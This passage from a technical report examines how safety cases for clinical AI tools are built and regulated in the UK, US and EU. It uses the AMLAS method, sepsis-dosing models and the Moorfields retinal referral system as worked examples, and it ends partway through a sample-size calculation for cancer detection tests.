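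US regulation has moved towards less review of such tools. Some decision-support software falls outside the legal definition of a medical device, but the FDA's 2022 guidance did not extend this exemption to software that produces a risk score. According to Mondaq's *FDA Loosens The Reins*, the agency removed that restriction in January 2026 and gave a risk score as an example of software it would not enforce device rules on, as long as the input data have established relevance. Not every sepsis score will qualify, but if one does, no regulator will have checked its development evidence before the hospital sees it.

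### Who has to do what in late 2026

Laws divide responsibility between manufacturers and hospitals at roughly the same point as the pattern does, but most of them require much more of the manufacturer.

| Rules | Manufacturer | Hospital | Is a safety case necessary? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NHS standards in England | DCB0129: manage clinical risks from design to delivery | DCB0160: manage the risks of deployment and use | Yes, one from each |
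| UK device rules | Show conformity, monitor the product and report serious incidents | No general duty to argue that a deployment is safe | No, but a useful format |
| US device rules | Obtain FDA authorisation where the law requires it | Report deaths and serious injuries linked to devices | Not in general |
| EU device rules | Meet the safety and performance requirements | Depends largely on national law | No, but a useful format |
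| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Manage risks, govern data, document the system and inform deployers | Follow the instructions, provide competent oversight, monitor use and keep logs | No, but a useful format |

In England, the two NHS standards correspond closely to the two branches of the pattern. Each requires a hazard log, a safety case and a clinical safety officer. The officer is a registered health or care professional who signs off the technology as safe to use. The manufacturer's documents serve as evidence for the hospital. NHS England's *Clinical Safety*, a set of requirements for suppliers, requires these documents to be good enough for deploying organisations to make an informed risk assessment. Under DCB0160, the hospital must also carry out any controls the manufacturer passes to it and assess its local risks, as the NHS's *DCB Standards vs ISO 14971* explains.

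According to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*, health and care bodies must still only "have regard to" the current versions of the standards, which date from 2018, although NHS England describes them as mandatory. Parliament has since strengthened the underlying law. A change that took effect in July 2025 replaced "have regard to" with "must comply", and another in February 2026 allowed the duty to cover IT suppliers. NHS England expects future revisions of the standards to use these powers.

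Such a revision is under way. NHS England's *Review of digital clinical safety standards* gives the dates of the public consultation as 29 June to 11 September 2026. NHS England first held 11 focus groups, all of which wanted the requirements to stay mandatory. They also found that the standards dealt inadequately with AI and that the enforcement mechanisms were too weak. NHS England plans to publish a response with its proposed approach.

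Two of the consultation questions concern the division of the argument. NHS England asked whether the standards should cover an organisation's accountability for risks that can transfer across systems, which is the problem of hazards without owners. It also asked whether the standards should apply to medical devices. If they do not, a hospital installing a product like Paige's might no longer need a DCB0160 safety case for it, and the deployment branch would lose its clearest legal basis for many clinical AI tools.

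The current standards also leave authors to decide what evidence a learned model needs. Gigiu (2025), in *Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety*, observes that they do not define how a safety case should demonstrate transparency or deal with a model whose performance drifts. He proposes adding explanations of the model's outputs at five points in the process, but illustrates this only with a simulated sepsis warning system, so the proposal has not yet been tested in a real deployment. He argues in part that AI can give different outputs for identical inputs. This is true of some systems, but a locked model like Paige's can always give the same output for the same image and still fail because a hospital's images differ from those in its tests.

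In the UK, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates devices mainly through their manufacturers. A manufacturer must collect data from the day the first device becomes available until the last could reasonably still be in use, according to the MHRA's guidance on the post-market rules, *The Medical Devices (Post-market Surveillance Requirements) (Amendment) (Great Britain) Regulations 2024*. The MHRA's *Vigilance reporting requirements* also counts some mistakes by hospital staff as incidents, including those in which poor design or inadequate information prevented people from using the device safely. An error on a ward can therefore expose a fault in the development argument, but the manufacturer will learn of it only if the hospital reports what happened.

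The boundary between development and deployment may move. The MHRA has asked for evidence on how to divide responsibility between regulators, companies and healthcare organisations, according to Arnold & Porter's *Virtual And Digital Health Digest*. The responses were due by February 2026 and were to inform a national commission on the regulation of AI in healthcare.

In the United States, the FDA's January 2025 draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, recommends that manufacturers describe the device's users and place in the clinical workflow, explain where the data came from, report performance in relevant groups of patients and plan for monitoring after release. It does not require them to connect this evidence in a safety case, although the FDA's 2014 guidance on infusion pumps recommended that manufacturers submit one. For AI, a manufacturer could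 use the development branch to organise a submission, but a hospital would write the deployment branch for its own benefit.

*Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (European Union, 2017) requires a device to be safe and suitable for its intended purpose "during normal conditions of use". The manufacturer therefore has to consider conditions in hospitals, though it cannot inspect every hospital. Devices fall into four risk classes, and the class determines whether an independent notified body must assess the device before sale (European Commission, 2025).

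The AI Act adds duties for both sides. It treats AI in a medical device as high-risk if a notified body must assess the device. The provider, usually the manufacturer, must then give deployers the information they need to interpret the output. A hospital that controls the input data, such as its slides or photographs, must make sure the data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the intended purpose. If the hospital substantially modifies the system, it can become the provider and take on the provider's duties.

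These high-risk duties do not yet apply. An amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as *The National Law Review* reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The later date applies to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, including medical devices. The Commission has also proposed changes to device law that could put some software in lower risk classes, Arnold & Porter reports. Software that no longer needed a notified body would also fall outside the high-risk category by this route, so the duties that apply in 2028 may not cover the same products as the present text.

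### A second stage of regulation

Since approval cannot cover every way of installing a product, Jia and colleagues call for "a two-stage regulatory process", with a second stage that examines the specifics of deployment. They give the idea one sentence and do not say who would do the review, what it would cost or whether a hospital would have to wait for permission.

Hospitals in England already do much of the work of a second stage, but without the regulator. The hospital in the study validated Paige's software internally, then got approval from the department and the hospital trust. The department must keep monitoring the software, with the aim of obtaining accreditation under the international standard for medical laboratories. A formal second stage would add an outside reviewer who could refuse approval.

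The study gives moderate support for this. When the team compared its analysis with the manufacturer's hazard log, it replaced one general hazard, wrong grading or measurement of a cancer, with four more specific ones. It also identified the extra control against mismatched patients. However, it judged the risk of missed cancers and false alarms to be the same as before, and found no risk that needed further controls. Two of the seven authors worked for Paige at the time, although their involvement also gave the team knowledge that outsiders would have lacked. The second analysis found things the first one missed, but the comparison doesn't show that compulsory review would prevent harm.

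The burden would fall mostly on hospitals. Of the three trusts in the project, one connected Paige's software to its laboratory record system, another connected it to its specimen-tracking system, and the third exported images daily and uploaded them to the cloud. A strict second stage could require three submissions for identical software. Each would take time from pathologists, safety specialists and IT staff, on top of the cost of scanners, networks and cybersecurity. The hospital in the study had specialists who could build the missing tools. A hospital without them would have to buy that expertise or go without the product, and if the product reduces missed cancers, the delay would also harm patients.

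Reusable arguments could reduce the work. SAFR's deployment patterns may help, but the University of York does not name their modules on its project page, so Goals 3.1 to 3.3 should not be taken as SAFR's own list. The project also found considerable overlap between the main risk management standards in healthcare, so one piece of evidence should satisfy several of them. Hospitals with the same record system and scanners could share most of a deployment argument and test only what differs.

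NHS England's consultation also raised the possibility of lighter requirements for lower-risk products, which would suit a second stage as well. An outside review is easiest to justify where a local difference could lead to missed disease without anyone noticing, as with a tool that reads biopsies. For a tool whose failures are obvious and easy to correct, a DCB0160 safety case that inspectors actually read would probably achieve most of the benefit at a much lower cost.

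## Turning clinical hazards into safety requirements for the AI component

The development branch of the pattern starts with Goal 2.1, the claim that the safety requirements address every known hazard the component can contribute to. A safety requirement states what the component must or must never do to keep a risk acceptable. Later tests are unlikely to expose a missing requirement, because testers check a model against the requirements they have.

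AMLAS, the York method behind this branch, has six stages: safety assurance scoping, safety requirements, data management, model learning, model verification and model deployment. The first two produce the requirements, and the other four produce the evidence that the model meets them. Hawkins and colleagues expect developers to repeat stages, so after a failed test a team may go back to collect more data or even rewrite a requirement. Rewriting a requirement is sometimes right, but it is also an easy way to let a poor model pass, so the safety case should record the reason for the change.

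### From a hazard to a number

Stage 1 begins with the hazards of the whole system, such as a ward where clinicians, software and infusion pumps together deliver a drug. The safety team works out how each hazard could arise and sets system safety requirements to control it. The team then allocates to the AI component the requirements it has to meet. These requirements don't mention AUC or any other machine learning metric, because they should hold whatever technology the developers choose.

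The allocation depends on the software and people around the component. Hawkins and colleagues accept that a conventional software backup may reduce what the team has to show about the model. They also want the team to consider human oversight and its weaknesses, including automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's advice too readily.

Stage 2 turns each allocated requirement into something developers can measure. AMLAS calls for at least a performance requirement, which sets a threshold the model must reach, and a robustness requirement, which gives the range of conditions in which the model must still reach it.

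Paterson and colleagues illustrate both stages with a self-driving car that has to obey stop signs. The hazard is that the car fails to stop and causes a collision. From factors such as the camera's frame rate and the car's braking distance, they derive the requirement that the object detector must correctly detect a stop sign within 80 metres in 95% of video frames. They translate this into a requirement that the model have a mean average precision (a combined score for finding and locating objects) of at least 0.90. The robustness requirement is that the score stays that high in specified amounts of rain, fog and glare.

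The translation is the step in such a chain most likely to fail. An average of 0.90 does not guarantee detection in 95% of the frames that matter, so the team has to show that a model meeting the required average also meets the detection requirement. Paterson and colleagues describe two common ways to check this: expert review, or a simulation of realistic situations using a model that only just meets its requirements.

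AMLAS also assumes that the wider safety process identified the right system requirements. In the pattern for clinical care, Goal 2.1 turns that assumption into a claim that the manufacturer must support.

### Four hazards in sepsis treatment

Imperial College's AI Clinician recommends doses of intravenous fluids and vasopressors for patients with sepsis. The fluids maintain blood volume, and the vasopressors raise blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels. The system used reinforcement learning, in which software tries to maximise a reward, to learn a policy, which is a rule that picks an action for each patient's condition. Each of the 25 possible actions combines one of five fluid levels with one of five vasopressor levels. The original reward depended on whether the patient was alive 90 days after admission to intensive care.

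When Yan Jia, a safety researcher at the University of York, applied AMLAS to the system, she noticed that it had no fixed rules against obviously dangerous decisions, according to the university's *Rewards and reprimands* (2022). A reward for survival discourages a dangerous dose only indirectly, and only if the data contain enough patients who received that dose and died.

Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) defined such decisions in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*. Experts do not agree on the best treatment for sepsis, so the team's clinicians described doses that were clearly too small or too large. The team then looked for these doses at 984,269 points in patients' treatment, using MIMIC-III, a public database of US intensive care records. In the table, blood pressure is mean arterial pressure, and venous pressure is central venous pressure, a rough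 guide to whether a patient has too little or too much fluid. Both are in mmHg.

| Hazard | Patient's condition | Unsafe decision | Times the condition occurred | Clinicians' unsafe decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Untreated low blood pressure | Blood pressure below 55 | No vasopressor and at most 20 mL of fluid an hour | 29,089 | 15,630 (54%) |
| B. Too much vasopressor | Blood pressure above 95 | More than 0.65 µg of vasopressor per kg per minute | 118,869 | 2,986 (2.5%) |
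| C. Untreated lack of fluid | Blood pressure 55 or below, venous pressure 5 or below | No fluid | 661 | 356 (54%) |
| D. Too much fluid | Blood pressure 75 or above, venous pressure 15 or above, over 10 litres of fluid accumulated | More than 240 mL of fluid an hour | 9,409 | 3,517 (37%) |

By these definitions, clinicians left very low blood pressure untreated more than half the time. Either their care was alarmingly poor or the definitions include decisions that were not dangerous. Festor and colleagues found some support for the second explanation. Clinicians were more likely to leave low pressure untreated when the patient's other signs were fairly good, and the records probably still included some dying patients whose treatment had deliberately been limited. Clinicians may also aim for high blood pressure after certain kinds of bleeding around the brain. An "unsafe" decision here is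 therefore one that needs a good reason, which the records often don't contain.

The original AI Clinician made fewer unsafe decisions than the clinicians for hazards A, B and D. For hazard C, which had by far the fewest cases, the difference was not statistically significant. Because doctors have no agreed cut-off for low or high blood pressure, the team repeated the comparison over a range of limits, a sensible check that the result does not depend on one arbitrary number. The statistical test is less convincing because it treats the decisions as independent, although many are successive decisions about the same patient. The differences are therefore less certain than they appear.

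A full AMLAS chain for the fourth hazard might look like this. The clinical limits come from the study, but the wording and the 1% figure are invented.

| Step | Requirement for hazard D |
|---|---|
| System safety requirement | Patients who already have too much fluid do not receive large infusions. |
| Allocated to the AI component | The component does not recommend the highest fluid dose for these patients. |
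| Performance requirement | When a patient meets the limits for hazard D, the model recommends more than 240 mL an hour in at most 1% of cases. |
| Robustness requirement | The rate stays at or below 1% if the blood pressure limit moves by 5 mmHg in either direction. |

Festor and colleagues give the clinical limits but no maximum rate for the hazard. Without one, "better than clinicians" becomes the criterion by default, which is a low bar because clinicians created the hazard in 37% of the relevant cases. The team also had no good sepsis simulator for exploring dangerous doses, so the justification for the limits rests mostly on expert judgement.

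### Retraining the model with penalties

The team then changed the reward to subtract 30 points wherever a clinician's recorded decision matched one of the four hazards. They found by trial and error that this penalty was large enough to change the policy. They trained a second model with the new reward and compared it with the first.

| Policy | Unsafe decisions | Share of all 984,269 decisions | Estimated value |
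|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 21,489 | 2.2% | 0 |
| Original AI Clinician | 20,079 | 2.0% | 99.5 |
| Modified AI Clinician | 18,929 | 1.9% | 90 |

(The clinicians' counts for the four hazards add up to 22,489, exactly 1,000 more than the total here. Some decisions could count under two hazards, but the round difference may also be a slip.)

The modified model made 12% fewer unsafe decisions than the clinicians. The shares in the table look small because most patients at most times were in none of the four conditions. When a patient was in at least one, the clinicians' decision was unsafe roughly one time in seven and the modified model's roughly one time in eight. The counts come from the team's training data, so they don't show that the improvement would carry over to new patients.

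A penalty makes the model less likely to give an unsafe recommendation but does not rule one out. The team could instead have put a conventional rule after the model to block the doses in the first table. This would work well against overdoses, because software can cap the dose. It is less suitable for untreated low blood pressure, where the rule would have to choose a dose as well as reject one. A fixed limit would also block the occasional justified exception. Even so, for hazards B and D, a cap that a clinician can override looks more dependable than a penalty, and the team would have less to show about the model.

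The estimated value in the last column is the total reward the researchers expect each policy to earn. It fell from 99.5 to 90 after the change, but the new reward includes the penalties, so the two figures measure different things. Festor and colleagues point out that they expected some fall for that reason alone, and they conclude that the usual trade-off between safety and performance "is not really apparent here". That may be true, but the figures don't show how much of the fall comes from the penalties and how much, if any, from a real loss of benefit to patients.

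AMLAS needs some adaptation for systems of this kind, since Hawkins and colleagues wrote it mainly for supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts it as AMLAS-RL, using a delivery vehicle as its example. The paper does not settle how far the data and learning stages overlap, because a vehicle's reward influences which situations it explores and so which data it collects. The AI Clinician avoids that complication because it learns from a fixed set of records.

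### Limiting sudden changes in dose

Each of these four hazards concerns a single dosing decision. *Safety-Driven Design of Machine Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Jia, Lawton and colleagues, 2021) studies a hazard that appears only when two consecutive doses are compared. Norepinephrine, a common vasopressor, has a half-life of seconds or minutes, so clinicians normally change the dose gradually. A sharp drop can make the patient's blood pressure collapse, and a sharp rise can cause dangerously high pressure or an irregular heartbeat.

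The team found the hazard with a method called SHARD, in which analysts apply guidewords (omission, commission, early, late and incorrect) to each step of a process. The team listed 19 possible causes of a sudden change of dose, from a kinked line or a nurse's miscalculation to a reward function that was too coarse. Five causes lay in the model's design, training or data. From these the team derived requirements for the model, including that its inputs must contain enough information to control sudden changes and that its training must penalise hazardous behaviour. The overall requirement was that sudden changes in the recommended dose "shall be close to clinician practice".

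The researchers first trained a version of an existing reinforcement-learning model and tested it on the records of 2,160 patients. They counted the patients for whom it would have changed the vasopressor dose at least once by more than 0.75 µg per kg per minute in a single step. There were so many that the team modified the model in two ways. It gave the model a new input, the change from the previous dose, and it added a term to the loss function, the quantity that training tries to minimise:

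λ × max(|change in dose| − 0.75, 0)

The term is zero for changes of up to 0.75 and grows with any excess. The constant λ sets how heavily the excess counts against the model.

The 2021 article does not report how much this constraint reduced performance, but an earlier paper on the same work, *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Jia, Burden and colleagues, 2020), estimates the reward each policy would receive.

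| Policy | Patients with a sudden change in dose | Estimated reward |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 60 (3%) | 7.16 |
| Original model | 756 (35%) | 10.9 |
| Modified model | 170 (8%) | 8.07 |

The constraint prevented more than three-quarters of the sudden changes, but it also removed about three-quarters of the model's estimated advantage over clinicians, which fell from 3.74 to 0.91. These figures are easier to compare than those for the AI Clinician, because the team put its penalty in the loss function and did not change the reward. If the original advantage was real, the constraint removed a large benefit to patients, but it may have removed little or none if much of that advantage came from errors in the estimate.

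Jia and colleagues consider the overall requirement met, but the modified model still produced sudden changes in nearly three times as many patients as the clinicians did. Whether that counts as "close" is a matter of opinion. A requirement of, say, no more than 4% would have defined "close" before anyone saw the results, and this model would have failed it.

The limit of 0.75 has a weakness too. The model chooses among five vasopressor levels, with typical doses of 0, 0.04, 0.135, 0.27 and 0.786. A jump from 0 to the highest level exceeds the limit. A jump from 0.04 to the highest level is a change of 0.746, so it is neither counted nor penalized, although the two jumps would affect a patient in almost the same way.

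### What past records cannot show

Both teams tested their models on records of past care. A record shows what clinicians gave a patient and what happened next, but not what would have happened on a different dose. Suppose a patient with a blood pressure of 52 received no vasopressor and survived, but the model recommends one. The drug might have prevented kidney damage or caused a fatal heart rhythm, and the record cannot show which.

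Researchers use off-policy evaluation to estimate the results of a policy that nobody followed. In the York study, they used the records to simulate how patients' conditions change after each treatment, then calculated the reward the new policy would receive in that simulation. The estimate is least reliable where the policy differs from what clinicians did. Clinicians in the test records gave vasopressors 15% of the time, whereas the original model would have given them 38% of the time and the modified model 24%.

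Missing information can also bias the estimate. Clinicians tend to give more of a drug to patients who look worse, so if the record does not capture how ill a patient looked, the drug will seem more harmful than it is. Festor and colleagues recalculated their values on 2,000 random resamples of the data, and the results for the modified policy mostly fell between 89.2 and 90. This narrow range does not rule out bias, because every resample is missing the same information.

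Jia and colleagues also found that mortality was lowest among patients who received the doses the model recommended, which they took as a sign that the policy was effective. But those patients may have been less ill, and their treatment so obvious that clinicians chose the same doses as the model.

Records are more useful for finding hazardous recommendations than for measuring benefit. A tester can check whether a model would recommend a large infusion for a patient with too much fluid just by entering that patient's data and reading the output. But the test covers only situations that arose under the clinicians' care. If a hospital followed the model, patients would reach different conditions, in which the hazards might be more or less common. The Imperial team planned to test the AI Clinician next in a simulated intensive care unit, where researchers could observe clinicians' responses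 to its advice without endangering anyone.

### How two manufacturers set their targets

The sepsis researchers started from hazards and worked towards measures. Manufacturers A and B, the companies in the SAFR workshops, both used performance and robustness measures, but Laher and colleagues found that neither explicitly derived them from system safety requirements, leaving the link implied. The review does not suggest that either company broke any rules, and both said they could follow the first stage of AMLAS.

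Manufacturer B set a target of an AUC above 0.80 but only implied its link to a hazard, so a reviewer cannot tell which hazard the target controls or why it is 0.80 rather than 0.85. The company could have started from the hazard that no coach contacts a high-risk person, decided how often the service could tolerate this, and turned the answer into a minimum sensitivity at the threshold it uses. Manufacturer A addressed robustness by keeping unreadable images out of the tool. This protects the accuracy figures, but somebody also has to decide what happens to the patients whose images are excluded, as the Thai eye clinics discovered.

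The University of York concludes on its project page that AMLAS "aligns closely with actual practice". That seems fair for steps such as testing a model on unseen data. It is less true of deriving requirements, and lack of time may be part of the reason. Manufacturer B told the researchers that its engineers want to deploy models and could see safety as extra work that takes them away from their core role.

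### Finding the hazards

NHS Digital wrote its supplementary guidance partly to help with this step. The guidance tells manufacturers to map the clinical pathway, set a boundary of responsibility and search for hazards that arise from people and information as well as technology, all before they begin stage 1 of AMLAS. It lists six techniques for finding hazards and advises that one may not be enough. The table describes four of them, using invented questions about a sepsis tool as examples.

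| Technique | How it works | Question it might raise |
|---|---|---|
| Preliminary hazard analysis | Looks for broad hazards early in development | Could the tool delay treatment? |
| Structured what-if technique (SWIFT) | Asks "what if" and "how could" questions | What if the blood pressure monitor stops sending data? |
| SHARD | Applies guidewords to flows of information | What if a laboratory result arrives late? |
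| Functional resonance analysis method (FRAM) | Models how people and technology interact in practice | What do nurses do when the advice changes during a handover? |

The two sepsis studies support the advice to use more than one technique. Festor and colleagues looked for underdoses and overdoses but did not include sudden changes, which the York team found with SHARD. Festor and colleagues also name hazards that their model does not yet address, such as rapidly infusing fluid into a patient with heart failure.

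The guidance adds requirements that a search for wrong doses might miss. One should cover data drift, a change over time in the patients or measurements that the model receives. Others may cover fairness between groups of patients, or whether clinicians can understand the output. NHS Digital also warns that the data may contain too few cases of a rare condition to test whether a model recognises it. In the AI Clinician's data, hazard C arose at only 661 of nearly a million points.

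NHS Digital wants health professionals to take part explicitly in identifying hazards and setting requirements, though Laher and colleagues acknowledge that these professionals' time is hard to get. The York team consisted of two safety engineers, two machine-learning engineers and one intensive care consultant. It did not include a nurse, although the team itself reports that nurses usually adjust the dose at the bedside.

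## Evidence from data, model and testing

A limit such as "at most 1% of cases" gives developers a target but does not show that a model has reached it. Goals 2.2 and 2.3 of the pattern are the claims that the data are adequate and that the trained model meets its requirements on unseen cases. The last four stages of AMLAS produce the evidence for these claims.

| AMLAS stage | What the team does | Main evidence |
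|---|---|---|
| 3. Data management | Decides what the data must contain, then collects and checks them | Data requirements and the reasons for them, a log of how the team produced the data, results of the checks |
| 4. Model learning | Trains candidate models and chooses one | Development log, internal test results |
| 5. Model verification | Tests the chosen model independently of its developers | Verification results, reasons for the choice of verification data |
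| 6. Model deployment | Installs the model on its intended hardware and connects it to the wider system | Log of deployment assumptions, results of integration tests |

Stage 3 produces three sets of data. Developers train and adjust models on the development data, then compare the candidates on the internal test data. They do not see the verification data until they have settled on a model.

Paterson and colleagues want developers to record each choice they make in training a model, and the reason for it, in the development log. The log is especially useful when several candidate models meet the requirements. If one misses fewer cancers and another raises fewer false alarms, a reviewer needs to know why the team chose the one it did.

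In stage 5, the testers try to find failures, so the verification data should contain a higher proportion of difficult but realistic cases than clinical practice does. For an AI component that reads mammograms, these might include dense breasts and poorly positioned images. The miss rate on these cases does not represent the rate for ordinary patients, so the team also needs a sample in which cases occur in their usual proportions.

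For some models, a team can go beyond testing and prove mathematically that small changes to an input will not change the output. These proofs do not yet scale to many of the large networks in industrial use. They may also cover the wrong changes. For example, a proof that slight noise in an image will not affect the result does not cover a patient moving during the scan.

Stage 6 has a similar name to the pattern's deployment branch but a narrower purpose. It checks that the model still meets its requirements once it is part of a larger system. Paterson and colleagues give the example of a small device that needs a lighter version of the software. That version stores the model's numbers less precisely, so the team has to repeat its verification tests on the device itself. They also report that deploying an AI tool for prostate cancer diagnosis revealed a hazard nobody had identified during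 design. The tool could correctly flag a slide but mark too little of the tissue. This discovery prompted a review of the hazard analysis from stage 1.

### Four properties of adequate data

AMLAS divides the claim that the data are adequate into four smaller claims. The examples in the table are for an invented mammogram reader.

| Property | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | The data represent the setting in which the model will work. | The images come from the same kind of screening service, with the same scanners. |
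| Completeness | The data cover the range of conditions that the model has to deal with. | Every scanner contributes images of dense and less dense breasts, with and without cancer. |
| Accuracy | Errors in measurement, processing and labelling stay within stated limits. | A biopsy confirms each cancer. |
| Balance | Each class has enough cases. | There are enough cancers to learn from, although cancer is rare in screening. |

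Training data can seem complete but lack important combinations of features. Picardi, Paterson and colleagues, in *Assurance Argument Patterns and Processes for Machine Learning in Safety-Related Systems*, give the example of a tool for MRI scans from UK hospitals. If the hospitals use four models of scanner, the training data should include scans from all four. But the data could meet that requirement and still have no scans of older patients from one of the scanners. Four scanners, five age bands and three stages of disease make 60 combinations. Whoever writes the assurance case has to explain which combinations matter, because few manufacturers could collect scans for all of them.

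Balance can also conflict with relevance. Developers may want half the training images to show cancer so that the model has enough examples to learn from, although only a few in every thousand screening images do. A model trained on the balanced set will tend to overestimate how likely cancer is in the clinic. Developers usually correct for this by training on the balanced set and choosing the threshold on a second set with a mix of cases like the clinic's, and they should record this in the data log.

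For electronic patient records, *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Jia, McDermid and colleagues, 2022) adds conformance, meaning that the data follow defined formats and units. If a model treats a weight in pounds as kilograms, it could recommend more than double the correct dose.

NHS Digital advises manufacturers to consider bias under each of the four properties, rather than as a separate property. It warns against assuming that a hospital's own past records are unbiased just because the model will be used there. Past equipment, procedures and staff influenced what those records contain. If clinicians used to refer one group of patients later than others, a model trained on their decisions may learn to do the same. NHS Digital also wants health professionals to help judge whether the data are adequate, since an engineer may not notice that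 a clinically important type of patient is missing.

None of this establishes how much data a manufacturer needs. Paterson and colleagues list how to justify data properties from a safety perspective among the open questions. A data argument can therefore expose obvious gaps, but testing is needed to show whether the model learned what it needed.

### Five reasons to doubt a good result

The development branch follows the 2019 pattern from York, which begins with a claim that a model performs well enough. A test result supports the claim, but a reviewer could accept the result and still reject the claim, perhaps because the test patients were unlike those in the clinic. The pattern therefore has five assurance claim points, which mark where in the diagram the author has to argue separately for confidence in the operating environment, the benchmark, the model, the development data and the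 test data.

Its first subject was a system for triaging patients with retinal disease, which Google's sister company DeepMind developed with Moorfields Eye Hospital in London. *Clinically applicable deep learning for diagnosis and referral in retinal disease* (De Fauw, Ledsam and colleagues, 2018) describes the system. It reads optical coherence tomography (OCT) scans, which use near-infrared light to build a three-dimensional image of the retina, and suggests how soon a patient should see a specialist.

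The system has two networks. The segmentation network turns the scan into a map with 15 labels for healthy tissue, signs of disease and image faults. Its developers trained it on 877 scans. People had outlined the tissue by hand on about three of the 128 slices in each scan. The classification network uses only this map to suggest an urgent, semi-urgent or routine referral, or observation only. Its training set contained 14,884 scans from 7,621 patients. The final system combines the results of five copies of each network.

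De Fauw and colleagues tested the system on 997 other patients and compared it with four retina specialists and four optometrists. Using only the scans, the system made the wrong referral suggestion for 5.5% of patients. The two best specialists were wrong for 6.7% and 6.8%, a difference that could be due to chance, and the other six clinicians did significantly worse. In a second session, the clinicians also had a photograph of the retina and a summary of the patient's notes. Five then performed about as well as the system, which had only the scan, and three still did worse. The second comparison is more relevant to safety because clinicians in the hospital's "virtual" clinics normally have the patient's history as well as the scan.

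| Point of confidence | Evidence from the study | Question for a reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Operating environment | Scans from 32 Moorfields sites, on 37 scanners of two types | Do the results hold in other hospitals and on other scanners? |
| Benchmark | Eight clinicians with 3 to 21 years of experience | Is it safe enough to match them? |
| Model | Five copies of each network, with a readable map between them | Why does the second network choose a particular referral? |
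| Development data | 877 scans for the first network and 14,884 for the second | Did each of the more than 50 diagnoses have enough examples? |
| Test data | 997 patients outside the training set, with diagnoses confirmed later | Are the errors spread evenly across groups of patients? |

The study shows why the operating environment needs its own argument. When De Fauw and colleagues tested the system on scans from a type of scanner that was new to it, its error rate was 46.6%. After they retrained the first network with 152 scans from the new scanner and left the second unchanged, the system made four errors in 116 patients, or 3.4%. This is an impressive improvement, but with so few patients the true error rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 9%. On a third type of scanner, retraining with six scans reduced the error rate only from 16.4% to 9.8%.

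When Picardi and Habli turned the study into an assurance case, they included the claim that the segmentation network produces maps that do not depend on the scanner. However, that network has to learn each new scanner type before its maps are reliable, although the second network can work with maps from different scanners. They also supported the claim with AUCs of 99.21% and 99.93% on the two scanners. Those figures measure how well the whole system identifies urgent patients, so they are only indirect evidence about the maps, which could be wrong in places that do not affect the referral.

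Picardi and Habli limited their claims to Moorfields because they had no evidence that the results would generalise. They also did not develop the claim that clinicians could readily interpret the maps, and they acknowledged that the case did not directly address patient safety. De Fauw and colleagues measured the accuracy of referral suggestions, but not what happened to patients' sight when a clinic acted on them. They proposed a randomised trial as the next step.

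When Picardi and colleagues revised the pattern in 2020, they replaced the top claim about performance against a benchmark with a claim that the model meets its safety requirements. They also added a sixth point, which requires confidence in the verification results. The new top claim is an improvement because requirements can set stricter limits on the more harmful errors. De Fauw and colleagues had already accounted for harm by asking clinicians to weight each type of error by its likely harm, and the system scored better than all eight clinicians on this measure. A safety requirement would also fix the tolerable number of harmful errors before the test.

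### When the experts disagree

A tester needs to know the right answers to count errors. Even with all the available information, the eight clinicians in the retinal study agreed with one another on only 63.5% of cases. If one of them had supplied the answers, the test would have measured agreement with that clinician.

For the referral test, De Fauw and colleagues based the correct answer on what later examinations had revealed about each patient. That is probably the best available standard for a disease that eventually becomes apparent. For patients with several conditions at once, they used the majority opinion of the eight clinicians. This made the comparison slightly unfair to the system, because each clinician's own opinion counted towards the correct answer.

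Wrong labels can make a tool look worse than it is. Suppose 200 test patients are labelled as having cancer, but 10 of them are healthy. A perfect tool would flag the other 190 and appear to miss 5% of cancers. A tool could pass a test that allowed a 2% miss rate only by wrongly flagging some of the healthy patients.

The opposite mistake, in which a flawed model scores well, is more dangerous. If the same pathologists label the training and test slides, and they tend to overlook one faint pattern of cancer, the model may learn to overlook it too. Its errors will then match the test labels and be marked correct. More labels from the same people would not reveal these errors, so the team needs an outside source of truth, such as later biopsies or a second panel that works independently of the first.

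Where no such source exists, the safety case should at least report how often the experts disagreed and how the team settled the disagreements. It can then give separate results for cases with clear labels and cases with disputed ones. Good performance on the clear cases is useful evidence, but it should not support a claim about the disputed cases.

### Keeping the test independent

A test can overstate a model's performance if the model was trained on other scans from the same patients. The training set for the second retinal network contained almost two scans per patient, so dividing the data by scan could have put scans from the same patient in both the training and test sets. De Fauw and colleagues avoided this problem by testing the system on patients who were not in the training set.

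Reusing a test set to choose between models is a subtler source of error, because the winning score tends to be too high. Suppose that developers test 20 models on the same 100 cancers, and that each model would find 90% of cancers in the long run. If the models' errors are unrelated, the best model will probably find about 95 by luck alone. Real models trained on the same data make similar errors, so the effect is usually smaller.

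For this reason, Picardi and colleagues want a separate assurance team to create the verification data and keep them from the developers until the final model is ready. If the model fails and the developers study the failures to improve it, those cases have in effect become development data, so the next version must be tested on new ones. Collecting new cases is expensive for a rare disease, and the need for them gives manufacturers a reason to experiment earlier and treat verification as a last check.

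Test patients who are independent in this way may still be unrepresentative. The 997 patients in the retinal study were new to the system but came from the same hospital as the training data. About a quarter belonged in each of the four referral categories. If a clinic sees a different mix, the system's overall error rate could differ there even if it recognises each category as well as it did in the study.

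### How many cancers a test needs

Suppose a cancer detection tool must miss fewer than 2% of cancers to meet a safety requirement, and it misses none in the manufacturer's test. How many cancers must the test have included to show with 95% confidence that the tool meets the requirement?

If the true miss rate were exactly 2%, the tool would have a 98% chance of finding each cancer. Its chance of finding *n* independent cancers in a row would be 0.98 multiplied by itself *n* times. The manufacturer needs this chance to be no more than 5%, so that a tool which fails the requirement would rarely get through:

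0.98^*n* ≤ 0.05

*n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.98 ≈ 148.3

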